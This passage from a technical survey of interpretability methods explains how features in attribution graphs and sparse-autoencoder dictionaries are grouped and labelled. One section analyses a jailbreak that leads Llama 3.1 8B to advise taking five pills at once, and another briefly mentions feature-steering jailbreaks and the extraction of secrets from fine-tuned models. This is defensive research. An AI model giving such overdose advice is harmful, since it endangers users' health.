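To build supernodes by hand, an investigator reads each feature's top passages and promoted tokens, checks its connections, and merges the features that seem to do the same job. Fully annotating one graph can take one to two hours, according to Patel and colleagues. Software tools help with this work, but a person still has to decide which features belong together. *Circuit-Tracer* is an open-source library for building, annotating and intervening on these graphs, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. *CLT-Forge* (2026) includes an interface for defining groups, connecting them and intervening on a whole group at once.

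Two features might belong together because they have similar triggers, similar effects, or both. Grouping by triggers alone can combine features whose effects cancel. Suppose two features both fire on "Dallas", but one raises the logit of "Austin" by 2 and the other lowers it by 1.5. Ablating them together changes the logit by only 0.5, so the group looks unimportant even though each feature matters. Grouping by effects alone can also mislead. A "Texas" feature and a "say a capital" feature both promote "Austin", but they respond to different parts of the question, and merging them would hide the two separate routes to the answer.

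### Measuring triggers and effects

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) quantify both criteria and automate the whole process, from the graph to the labels. They trace each prompt in a set of related prompts with the neuron-based method the same team published in January, although their grouping method would also work with transcoder features. By default, they trace back from the model's five most likely next tokens and keep each neuron whose attribution is more than 0.5% of the total for those tokens.

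They then give each feature two attribution profiles for each prompt. If the feature has activation a, the profiles are

triggers: x⁽ⁱ⁾ · ∂a/∂x⁽ⁱ⁾ for each input token i

effects: a × ∂z(j)/∂a for each likely output token j

where x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the vector that represents token i at the model's input, and z(j) is the logit of token j. The first profile estimates how much each input token contributed to the feature's activation. The second estimates how much the feature contributed to each possible output.

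These profiles can include influences that top passages and promoted tokens miss. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's firing only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depended increasingly on text further back. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction did so from an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction.

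To compare two features, Arora and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity of their trigger profiles and of their effect profiles. Cosine similarity is 1 if two profiles point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They set negative values to zero and combine the two similarities, s and t, with a harmonic mean:

combined similarity = 2st / (s + t)

If two features' triggers have a similarity of 0.9 and their effects 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 and the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.09 / 1.0 = 0.18. A pair that scores 0.5 on both measures has the same ordinary mean, but its harmonic mean is 0.5. The harmonic mean is high only when both triggers and effects match, and it is zero for two "Dallas" features with opposite effects.

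They average this score over the prompts in which both features appear in the graph. A pair of features that never appear together also scores zero, which helps keep a Texas feature separate from a California feature even if each plays the same role on its own prompts.

The next step is spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the strengths of links between features. If S is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix containing each feature's total similarity to all the others, the method calculates

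L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

Spectral clustering takes the k eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian L with the smallest eigenvalues and uses their entries as k coordinates for each feature. Strongly linked features end up near one another, and the k-means algorithm then divides the features into k groups. The investigator has to choose k. A value that is too small puts features with different roles in the same group, while one that is too large splits a single role across several groups.

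Arora and colleagues compared this method with alternatives on prompts about state capitals. They looked for groups of similar size whose members resemble one another and do not have opposite effects. The table shows some of the results for 64 groups. Unevenness is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by the mean size. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when features resemble their own group more than the nearest other group.

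| Method | Unevenness (lower is better) | Silhouette score (higher is better) | Pairs with entirely opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, negative values set to zero | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| The same, without dividing by D | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| k-means on the joined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

The harmonic mean was best at separating opposite effects, as it was designed to be, but it was not best on every measure. The third method had a higher silhouette score but produced very uneven groups. With 16 groups, the second method produced more even sizes than the harmonic mean (0.25 compared with 0.34). A silhouette score of 0.19 is low, which suggests that many features are near the boundary between two groups.

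### Writing and testing the labels

To label a group, ADAG averages its members' profiles and gives the averages to a language model, which writes several descriptions of the triggers and several of the effects. As in the simulation tests for single features, a second model predicts the profile from each description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. ADAG keeps the highest-scoring description of each kind, and another model condenses the two into a short label.

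Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's, using eight groups that people had already assembled for the Dallas prompt. For triggers, the average scores were almost equal, at 0.774 for the model and 0.779 for the expert. For effects, the model scored 0.812 and the expert 0.648. The model had an advantage because its score was the best of 20 attempts, selected by the same scoring method. The result still suggests that people need not spend time writing the descriptions.

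The full process also recovered the main steps Llama 3.1 8B takes on the Dallas prompt. Setting the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Setting the "capital city first token" group to zero made the model answer "Texas" instead. Most of the other groups had little effect, including some for other places, such as "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids". An investigator can't tell from the labels alone which groups affect the answer.

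### A case of harmful medical advice

Arora and colleagues then used ADAG on a jailbreak that nobody had analysed by hand. In the prompt, the user complains about "ridiculous" advice, mentions five leftover pills, can't remember which to take next and is in a hurry. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes recommends taking all five at once. Earlier researchers had written 150 variants of the prompt, and the rate of harmful advice ranged from 0% to 88.5% depending on the variant.

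They traced all the variants, sorted the neurons into 20 groups, and steered each group on the original prompt by setting its activations to zero or doubling them. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 50 answers for each setting. Without steering, 28% of the answers were harmful and 5% were incoherent.

| Label | Neurons | Harmful: group set to zero | Harmful: group doubled | Incoherent: set to zero | Incoherent: doubled |
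|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% | 21% | 7% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% | 7% | 13% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% | 0% | 9% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% | 0% | 16% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% | 12% | 10% |

The first two groups plausibly explain the jailbreak. One responds to "pills" and makes the model more cautious, and the other responds to "ridiculous" and makes harmful advice more likely. Across the variants, harmful advice was less common where the first group had a stronger attribution (correlation −0.70) and more common where the second did (0.71). The steering results are consistent with both correlations. A comparison with random groups of 13 and 23 neurons would strengthen the case, particularly because setting the first group to zero also made a fifth of the answers incoherent.

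Two other labels suggest the opposite of what their features do. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, while removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled its frequency. The correlations didn't reliably predict these results either. "Medication safety deflection" had a correlation of −0.57 with harmful advice, yet doubling the feature increased the harm.

One possible reason is that the traces start from the model's prediction of the first token of its answer, so a group's effect profile covers only possible opening words, while the harm depends on the whole answer. A description that accurately predicts the profile can still be wrong about how the group affects the behaviour. For behaviours that develop over many tokens, the investigator should steer each group before relying on its label.

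### Giving the descriptions to a language model

Patel and colleagues asked how much a simpler method could achieve. They use no profiles or clustering algorithm. GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each feature from five top passages and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions in three passes:

1. It reads the 50 most influential features, names a set of groups, and assigns features to them or leaves them ungrouped.
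2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, mostly to existing groups.
3. It reviews the result, merging duplicates, renaming unclear groups, moving misplaced features and dropping irrelevant groups.

The instructions include much of the judgement a person would use. Features that represent a concept must stay separate from features that promote the word for it, so "Texas" and "say Texas" are different groups. Features that suppress a concept also need their own group. The model should normally leave grammatical features ungrouped and combine features for irrelevant senses of a word, such as the financial sense of "capital".

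At each pass, GPT-5 mini also sees the prompt and the three most likely next tokens. This helps it judge what is relevant, but it also lets it guess the expected explanation. For example, it could expect a Texas group because it knows that Dallas is in Texas. To limit this, the instructions require names to come from the features' descriptions, not from the prompt.

The researchers used two tests to compare the method with human annotations of 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B. In feature detection, a model reads a group's description and has to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belongs to the group. In text detection, it has to pick the five passages out of ten that activate the group's features.

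| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| All features, without the third pass | 92.3% | 82.1% | 250.1 | 11.1 |
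| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – | – |

The automatic groups scored well above random ones and about as well as the human groups or better. Their large lead over the human groups in feature detection probably overstates the difference. That test uses the same kind of description that the method used to build its groups. Its wrong options also come from ungrouped features, which are easier to reject because the method deliberately leaves out features that seem irrelevant. Text detection avoids the first problem, and the automatic and human groups scored almost the same on it. Other judge models gave similar results, although with Claude Haiku 4.5 the human groups were slightly ahead in text detection, 72.0% to 70.9%.

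The method found the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 prompts about capitals, which were split evenly between US states and other countries. In two of the three failures, the graph contained a suitable feature that the method had not grouped, and in the third it contained none. Setting the intermediate groups to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. These effects are better evidence than the labels alone, because a well-chosen label could not produce them.

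The method costs about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585. At that price, an investigator can annotate graphs without knowing in advance which will be interesting. The researchers annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, which would take a person at least 1,000 hours. GPT-5.4 rated the results, and the researchers reviewed the ten most promising and found two that interested them. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork of the Flathead River". Features for rivers were already active when it predicted "Fork", although the prompt did not mention water. The researchers suggest that the model had planned ahead, but they did not test this by intervening.

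### When the descriptions miss the computation

The main weakness of this approach is that the group names can leave out the steps of a computation, as happened with addition. Earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues had found that a model adds numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the answer. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts and had a language model classify the names of the 1,885 resulting groups. About 65% of the names described surface features of the text, such as a particular digit, and 29% described the output of a number. Only 12, less than 1%, described a step of the arithmetic.

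The groups nevertheless scored 87% in feature detection and 70% in text detection on a sample of 20 graphs, so a good score did not mean that the groups explained the calculation. Their labels, such as "year digits" and "plus as 'at least'", may fit the passages where the features fire in ordinary text, but they do not explain how the features work together in a sum. The method also ignores each feature's layer, token position and connections, which a person would look at.

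The method worked less well on neurons than on transcoder features, grouping only 21.6% of the neurons but 60.2% of the transcoder features on the prompts about capitals. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that many neurons lack a clear concept. The two sets are not quite comparable, because they kept about 148 neurons per graph and only 45 transcoder features, so the neurons probably included more minor ones. But the neuron version did lack some important groups, such as the one for Vermont that the transcoder version had on a prompt about Burlington. Attribution profiles may suit neurons better because they describe what a neuron does on the prompts under study, even if its top passages have no common theme.

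### Testing features with new prompts

Another way to find out what a feature does on a particular kind of prompt is to change the prompt and watch how the feature responds. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, start with a graph for one prompt and have a language model write four or five related ones. For the Dallas prompt, these include "A major city in Texas, USA, is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin". They record each feature's activation on every token and apply fixed rules, in this order:

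| Role | Main rule | Example of a group name |
|---|---|---|
| Detector for one word | Peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the prompts | Texas |
| Output promoter | Peaks on function words such as "is" or "the", from layer 7 onwards | Say (Austin) |
| Relationship | Fires across much of the prompt without a clear peak | (capital) related |
| Broader concept | Peaks mainly on content words, but not always the same one | Texas |

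The method names an output promoter after the content word that the function word introduces, searching up to seven tokens away. It then groups features with the same role and name. One feature in layer 20 shows why several prompts are necessary. On the original prompt, it peaked on "is" and looked like a detector for that word. On the related prompts, it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so the rules assigned it to "Say (capital)".

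For the Dallas prompt, the method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. Grouped features accounted for 83% of the incoming connections in the resulting graph, weighted by influence. A public annotation by a person reached 70% with only 21 features in five groups.

Birardi and Paulo test the groups with swaps like the earlier one from Texas to California. They suppress the groups for the original state, amplify those for a target state, and check whether the model gives the target's capital. They also try similar swaps for book authors, company founders and painters' first names, with 44,596 interventions in total. The workshop abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, gives the number as 45,596.

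One control replaced the chosen features with random ones from outside the named groups, matching the number of features in each layer. The other used the most influential features in the graph, adding them until their total influence matched that of the chosen groups.

| Subject | Pairs | Named groups, best setting | Random features, best setting | Most influential features, best strength | Named groups, fixed setting |
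|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% | 31.4% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% | 23.5% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% | 4.4% |

The named groups did much better than the controls, but Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups and many strengths for each pair, and the headline percentages count a pair as a success if any of them worked. The last column shows the results of using all the groups at one strength. Much of the difference from the headline percentages came from the groups for the name in the prompt, such as the city or the book's character, which interfered. Leaving them out, at the same strength, raised the success rate to 43.6% for states and 66.7% for books. An investigator could adopt that rule in advance, so these figures are a better guide to how the method would perform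 on new prompts.

The random control had fewer chances to succeed, with three draws instead of seven combinations. Its results for states are also odd, because random features succeeded in 4.6% of the tests at the fixed strength but in only 0.7% of pairs after the search, and a search can't do worse than its starting point. The two figures probably come from different scoring rules. The gap between named and random groups is far too large for this to explain. For paintings, the named groups' advantage over the most influential features was not statistically clear.

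A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the labels matter. With Texas fixed as the target, using the automatic groups produced "Austin" from 40 of the 49 other states, and using the human groups produced it from 38. Using the most influential features instead worked for at most six. When the researchers shuffled the labels on the human groups and tried the same combinations and strengths, none worked, so extra attempts alone don't explain the result. Attempts with the human groups amplified four features on average, compared with about 97 for the automatic groups, so most of the features in the automatic groups may be unnecessary.

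### Why suppressing a group does not test its label

The same experiments show that an investigator can't confirm a label just by removing the group and seeing the original answer disappear. At the fixed setting, random features often did this as well as the named groups, or better:

| Subject | Original answer removed by named groups | Original answer removed by random features |
|---|---|---|
| US states | 92.8% | 83.4% |
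| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% |

A swap is a much stricter test of a label than suppression, because any large enough disturbance can stop a model from giving its usual answer, while producing a particular new answer requires features that carry information about that answer. Swaps work only when the behaviour has clear alternatives, so it would be hard to define one for flattery.

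Failed swaps can also show that a label is too broad. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answer from the founder of Microsoft to the founder of Oculus, the model wrote "Rift", the name of a virtual-reality headset made by Oculus. The "company" group evidently represented the product more than the founder. A Kansas group made the model name Hutchinson, another city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka.

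Fixed rules make each decision easy to check, because an investigator can see which threshold put a feature in its group. Changing any one of the main thresholds by 10% moved at most 1.5% of the features to another role. However, the rules depend on the kind of prompt the researchers wrote them for, which in all four subjects involves recalling a fact in two steps. On a French prompt, the method produced incoherent results until the researchers added French function words to its list. It is also unclear what the related prompts should look like for a behaviour such as deception, which has no single answer word.

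### Asking questions and merging connected features

An investigator may want the answer to one question more than a full set of groups. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that answers plain-language questions, such as whether a prediction relies on irrelevant features, by following connections through the graph. Each type of task has its own written instructions and tools, including one for steering features. The agents need no extra training.

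They tested it on finding irrelevant features behind a probe's predictions, extracting secrets from models fine-tuned to conceal them, and producing jailbreaks by intervening on features. It roughly matched or beat task-specific methods that do not use the graph. This supports using agents to search a graph, but a correct answer doesn't show that the agent followed the right path. Where a simpler method did equally well, the graph may not have been necessary. The investigator also gets an answer to one question rather than groups of features to inspect and reuse.

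Graph coarsening instead merges features to make the search for a circuit faster. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) applies spectral clustering to the connections in the graph, then repeats the process to build several levels of larger groups. The groups are unlabelled. A neural network picks promising ones at the top level, and the search continues only inside those.

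Connection strength is a poor guide to whether features play similar roles. For example, Dallas features strongly activate Texas features, so a method that groups strongly connected features may merge two successive reasoning steps. It could also separate two Texas features that receive the same input and produce the same output, because they may have no direct connection. These errors matter less when the goal is to find features than when it is to explain the behaviour.

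Using the hierarchy improved the resulting circuits only slightly. On modular arithmetic, they preserved 91% of the model's performance, compared with 89% without it. Uddin and colleagues have not yet reported confidence intervals across repeated runs, so this difference may not be reliable. Their circuit for the same task in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had 347 nodes and 8,923 connections, and they acknowledge that people may not be able to interpret it. People would still need one of the other methods to group and label its features.

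### Choosing a method

The methods use different evidence, which largely determines how they fail:

| Method | Information used | Approximate cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Top passages, promoted tokens and connections | One to two hours per graph | Groups depend on the annotator's judgement |
| ADAG | Estimated triggers and effects on the prompts studied | About two seconds per prompt for tracing on four GPUs, plus grouping and labelling | Labels that fit the first output token but not the whole behaviour |
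| Patel and colleagues | Written descriptions of each feature | $0.05 to $0.60 per graph | Clear labels that miss the computation |
| Probe prompting | Activations on four or five related prompts | 14 to 24 minutes per graph on one GPU | Labels that are too broad, and rules that fail on other kinds of text |
| Graph coarsening | Connections between features | Up to about 28 hours for a 70-billion-parameter model | Successive steps merged into one group |

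None of the teams compares its groups with those of another automatic method, so the choice of method has to depend on the type of behaviour. Sorting descriptions is a sensible first step for a large number of graphs, because it takes little work and works well when each step corresponds to a recognisable concept. ADAG is better suited to neurons without clear descriptions and to sets of prompts that vary in how strongly they produce the behaviour, as in the medical case. Probe prompting suits questions with interchangeable answers, where the investigator can write related prompts and test the groups with swaps.

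Every method here also depends on the original graph. If the graph leaves out an attention step, or an error node hides the source of a feature, regrouping the remaining features won't recover what is missing. For any grouping that supports a swap, the investigator should also repeat the swap with the labels shuffled. If it succeeds about as often, the labels contain no useful information about what the groups do.

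## Grouping a whole dictionary after it has been trained

The groupings in the previous section start from a behaviour or a prompt. An investigator may instead want a map of the whole dictionary to see what a model represents before deciding what to study. Without chosen prompts, there are no attribution profiles to compare, and the number of features rises from hundreds to millions. The investigator therefore needs another definition of similarity, and different definitions produce different groups.

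### What counts as similar

| Basis | Two features are similar if | What the comparison requires |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | They add nearly the same vector to the reconstruction | The dictionary alone |
| Firing | They are active on the same text | Feature activations over a large body of text |
| Label | Their descriptions mean nearly the same thing | A label for every feature |
| Later effect | They influence the same features in later layers | Dictionaries for several layers and the connections between them |

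The usual measure of direction is the cosine similarity of the features' vectors in the decoder:

cos(i, j) = dᵢ · dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

A common measure of firing is the Jaccard similarity. If feature i fires on nᵢ tokens, feature j on nⱼ, and both on nᵢⱼ, then

J(i, j) = nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ + nⱼ − nᵢⱼ)

The result is 1 if the features always fire together and 0 if they never do.

The two measures can disagree sharply, because features with similar directions may almost never fire together. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, an informal post about clustering features by direction, describes a group in GPT-2 Small that includes one feature for "northern" and another for "southern". Suppose their cosine similarity is 0.8 and each fires on 1,000 of a million tokens. A token can't be both words, so the features might fire together on only two tokens, perhaps by mistake.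 Their Jaccard similarity would then be 2/1,998, or about 0.001.

The result also depends on whether we count features as firing together by token, which finds features that combine on a single word, or by block of text, which finds features that share a subject. If we split the same million tokens into blocks of 256, each feature might fire in 500 blocks and both in 300 of them, because texts that mention the north often mention the south. The Jaccard similarity then rises to 300/700, or 0.43.

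Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, measured how consistently features with similar directions fire together, using a dictionary of about 16,000 features from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. They recorded which features fired in the same 256-token blocks of 50,000 documents, then grouped the features by spectral clustering. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. Adding a third group mostly divided the prose features between short messages and dialogue, and scientific papers. The groups matched those based on direction far better than chance, by 954 standard deviations in one test, which rules out coincidence but doesn't show that the match was close. Features with similar directions fired together less consistently in the first layer than in the middle one.

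At a finer scale, grouping features by direction can fail to bring together features that jointly represent one concept. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts that a model arranges along a curve or surface, such as temperatures or the days of the week. An SAE tends to cover such a shape with many features that each respond to part of it, and these features can point in quite different directions. Among the features for years, some fire on a particular final digit and others on a decade, so 1984 activates features of both kinds.

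Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine features from Llama 3.1 8B, the three best for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). Cosine similarity and the correlation of activation strengths did not recover the three groups. The clearest separation came from the probability that one feature fires given that another does, and from a statistical model of firing described below. Nine hand-picked features are a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to rely on cosine similarity alone.

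Grouping features by their effects on later layers would come closest to grouping them by what they do in the model, but none of the five measures uses those effects. This approach would separate the two green-related features in the earlier grass example, but it needs several dictionaries and still misses influence that passes through attention.

### Nearest neighbours and two-dimensional maps

The simplest procedure starts from one feature and lists those closest to it. Templeton and colleagues did this in Claude 3 Sonnet by comparing feature directions. They found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, then Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, and further out, tourist attractions in other places, such as the Isle of Skye. Features near one for immunology covered diseases, vaccines and organ systems, with legal immunity further away. The features around one for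 "inner conflict" formed themes without clear boundaries.

A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so in practice an investigator keeps only each feature's links to its nearest neighbours. With 30 neighbours each, that leaves at most 30 million links. UMAP, the most common mapping method, uses such links to arrange the features in two dimensions so that linked features are close together and others are further apart.

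A flat map can't preserve all the distances between features. Four features at right angles to one another are all equally far apart, but no more than three points on a flat surface can be. Some features therefore end up closer together on the map than they should be and others further apart, and with thousands of dimensions this happens throughout the map. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, give an example from Gemma 2 2B in which two features for music albums are nearest neighbours in the original space but the map misrepresents how close they are.

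Gaps between clusters are also hard to interpret. In Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, features for formatting tokens and stock phrases, such as the knowledge cutoff date in every chat, form islands. Goodfire suggests that these features may have unusually large magnitudes, or that the model and the SAE may have memorised this text because it recurs so often. Neither explanation implies that the features in the islands are conceptually far from the others.

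A map can also be based on the meanings of the features' labels. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had GPT-5 mini label 36,864 features of a small model, SmolLM2, and converted the labels into vectors. They drew maps at several levels to avoid plotting every feature at once. The features visited most often in random walks between similar labels become landmarks on the coarser map. Selecting a landmark opens a finer map of the features around it. One landmark for symbols opened into 20 features, including groups for programming tokens and list separators.

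Maps are useful for browsing and for suggesting groups. Before relying on a group, an investigator should check the distances in the original space.

### Density clustering

A clustering algorithm groups features by a rule rather than by eye. Some algorithms need the number of groups in advance. For example, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses k-means to sort the labels of an image model's features into 30 groups. K-means always returns the number of groups requested and puts every feature in one of them, however poorly it fits.

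HDBSCAN instead looks for crowded regions and leaves the rest ungrouped. For each feature it finds the distance to the mth nearest neighbour, called the core distance, which is small where features are dense. With 1 − cos(i, j) as the distance between two features, it then calculates

r(i, j) = max(core(i), core(j), 1 − cos(i, j))

Suppose two features are 0.1 apart, but one has few other features nearby, so its core distance is 0.6. The algorithm treats the two as 0.6 apart, so an isolated pair doesn't form a group. The algorithm links features in order of r, keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of distances, and labels the remaining features as noise.

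The HDBSCAN post applied this to dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, with settings that allowed groups as small as three features. The group with "northern" and "southern" contained 17 features, all for compass directions, including four for north. Another contained features for different senses of "side", and a third contained features for days of the week. The days group is only one good group in GPT-2 Small, so it shows that grouping by direction sometimes works but doesn't contradict Bhalla and colleagues.

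The main problem is that the algorithm leaves most features ungrouped. In every layer of Gemma 2 2B, it labelled more than 90% of the features as noise. In GPT-2 Small, it grouped about 35% of the features in the best layer, but with some settings it labelled more than 90% of those in the last layer as noise. The groups it finds are interesting, but an investigator can't treat them as a summary of the dictionary.

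### Co-activation networks

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom instead group features that fire together. They count how often each pair fires on the same token, convert the counts to Jaccard similarities, and use these as the link strengths in a network of features. Nearly all the features are weakly connected at first, so they raise a threshold and delete the links below it until the largest connected piece has no more than 200 features. Each remaining piece with at least two features is a group, and features with no links left are isolated.

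One group of features in Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. A hub feature fires in every case, and other features mark "one of", "some of" and "all of". The model combines these features to different degrees depending on the amount. "Many of" activates the "some" feature more than the "all" feature, while "almost all of" does the reverse. Labelling each feature separately would not show how they work together.

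The threshold applies to the whole dictionary, so one dense region can change the groups everywhere else. In Gemma 2 2B, many features fired on the token that marks the start of a text. This linked them so strongly that the search produced a very high threshold, and Clarke and colleagues had to exclude such tokens. Features can also be grouped through a chain. If A fires with B and B with C, all three end up in one group even if A and C never fire together.

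In GPT-2 Small, larger dictionaries had smaller groups and a smaller share of features in groups, although that share eventually levelled off. Clarke and colleagues conclude that this kind of grouping is mainly a property of small dictionaries. It may therefore be least useful for large dictionaries, which most need summarising.

Plain co-firing has another weakness. Features that cover different parts of one concept may avoid firing together, and features that fire on nearly everything appear related to everything. Bhalla and colleagues address both with an Ising model, borrowed from physics. It sets sᵢ to 1 if feature i is active and −1 if not, and fits the probability of each pattern of activity as

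p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires in general. After allowing for all the other features, Jᵢⱼ (unrelated to the Jaccard similarity) is positive if two features tend to fire together and negative if they exclude each other. Strong values of either sign count as evidence that two features belong together. On a full dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found an unexpected one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call grouping after training a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the pattern less clear.

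### Feature families

Jaccard similarity is poor at linking a broad feature to a narrow one. Suppose an "astronomy" feature fires on 10,000 documents and a "black holes" feature on 100 of those. Their Jaccard similarity is only 0.01, even though the narrow feature never fires without the broad one. A one-way measure solves this:

share(i → j) = nᵢⱼ / nᵢ

The share is 1 from black holes to astronomy and 0.01 in the other direction, which also shows which feature is the broader.

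*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses this measure to find feature families, each with a broad parent and narrower children. Its dictionaries describe text embeddings of the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers. Each embedding is a single vector that represents a whole abstract, so two features fire together if they fire on the same abstract.

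The researchers first discarded features whose labels predicted firing poorly. They removed links with a share below 0.1, then kept the strongest links that connect the features without forming loops. Each link points from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one. A family consists of a feature with no parent and all the features reached by following links from it. The researchers then deleted the parents and repeated the process, making three passes, so that a feature could appear in a second, finer family. Where two families shared more than 60% of their combined members, they kept only one.

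The median family had five to seven features, depending on the dictionary. In astrophysics, children fired with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with one another, which is consistent with a parent covering separate subtopics. In computer science the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5, so the structure was much less clear. GPT-4o wrote a description of each family and used it to predict which abstracts would activate the members. Between 23% and 41% of features belonged to a family whose description met the researchers' accuracy standard.

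These families may not carry over to a language model's own activations, where features fire on single tokens and often track grammar or position. *From Atoms to Trees* (2026) and *Tree SAE* (2026) instead build parent and child features into the dictionary during training.

### Breaking features into shared parts

The methods so far treat features as whole units. A meta-SAE takes them apart. It is an SAE whose training data are the directions of another SAE's features, so it rebuilds each direction from a few shared parts:

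dᵢ ≈ b + Σₖ gₖ(i) mₖ

where mₖ is the direction of part k and gₖ(i) is how much of it feature i contains. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, trained one on 49,152 features of GPT-2 Small, with 2,304 parts and about four per feature. A feature for Albert Einstein had six:

| Part | Weight |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
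| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

The parts are ingredients of a feature's direction. Bussmann and colleagues explain that a text about Einstein nearly always involves science and Germany too, so the sparsest dictionary has a single feature that adds all of these at once. Although there are about 21 times fewer parts than features, the parts don't work as the next level of a hierarchy, because a higher level should consist of categories that contain the features below. Einstein belongs to the category of scientists, but not to a category of electricity, and a group based on the capital E would put Einstein with unrelated words.

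The parts also resemble ordinary features from a smaller dictionary. Many had a close match in a 3,072-feature dictionary for the same layer, which gave a similar breakdown of the Einstein feature. Bussmann and colleagues warn that the parts may not be more basic than the features, and that the breakdown loses information. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), a later paper on the method, reports that the parts explained 55% of the variance in the features' directions. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

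Meta-SAEs are more useful for finding what features have in common. When a "talk" feature split into several in a larger dictionary, all the new features the researchers list contained a part for talking, and most also contained other parts, such as one for verbs at the start of a sentence. An investigator can use the shared part to group the features that came from a split.

### Naming groups, then groups of groups

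These methods still leave a large dictionary too long to read in one sitting, so an investigator can have a language model summarise it in stages. The investigator first sorts the features into small groups using any of the measures above, and the model names each group from its members' labels. The model then sorts those names into larger groups, names them, and repeats this until the list is short enough.

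With groups of 30, a million features shrink quickly:

| Level | Number of entries | Features under each entry |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Groups | About 33,000 | 30 |
| Groups of groups | About 1,100 | 900 |
| Top level | About 37 | 27,000 |

The model has to write about 34,500 names. A person can read the 37 names at the top level in a minute or two, then reach any single feature by reading 30 entries at each of the three levels below, for a total of 127 entries.

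Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) mapped 16,384 features of a Gemma dictionary in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, with hierarchical clusters and names written by a language model. They give no error rate for the names. Many of the features concern programming, which probably reflects the training data. A tree of clusters can also be built from the top down. *Unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* does this by repeatedly splitting a model's raw activations, without an SAE. It divides a "nouns" cluster into physical things and social or abstract ones, then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups.

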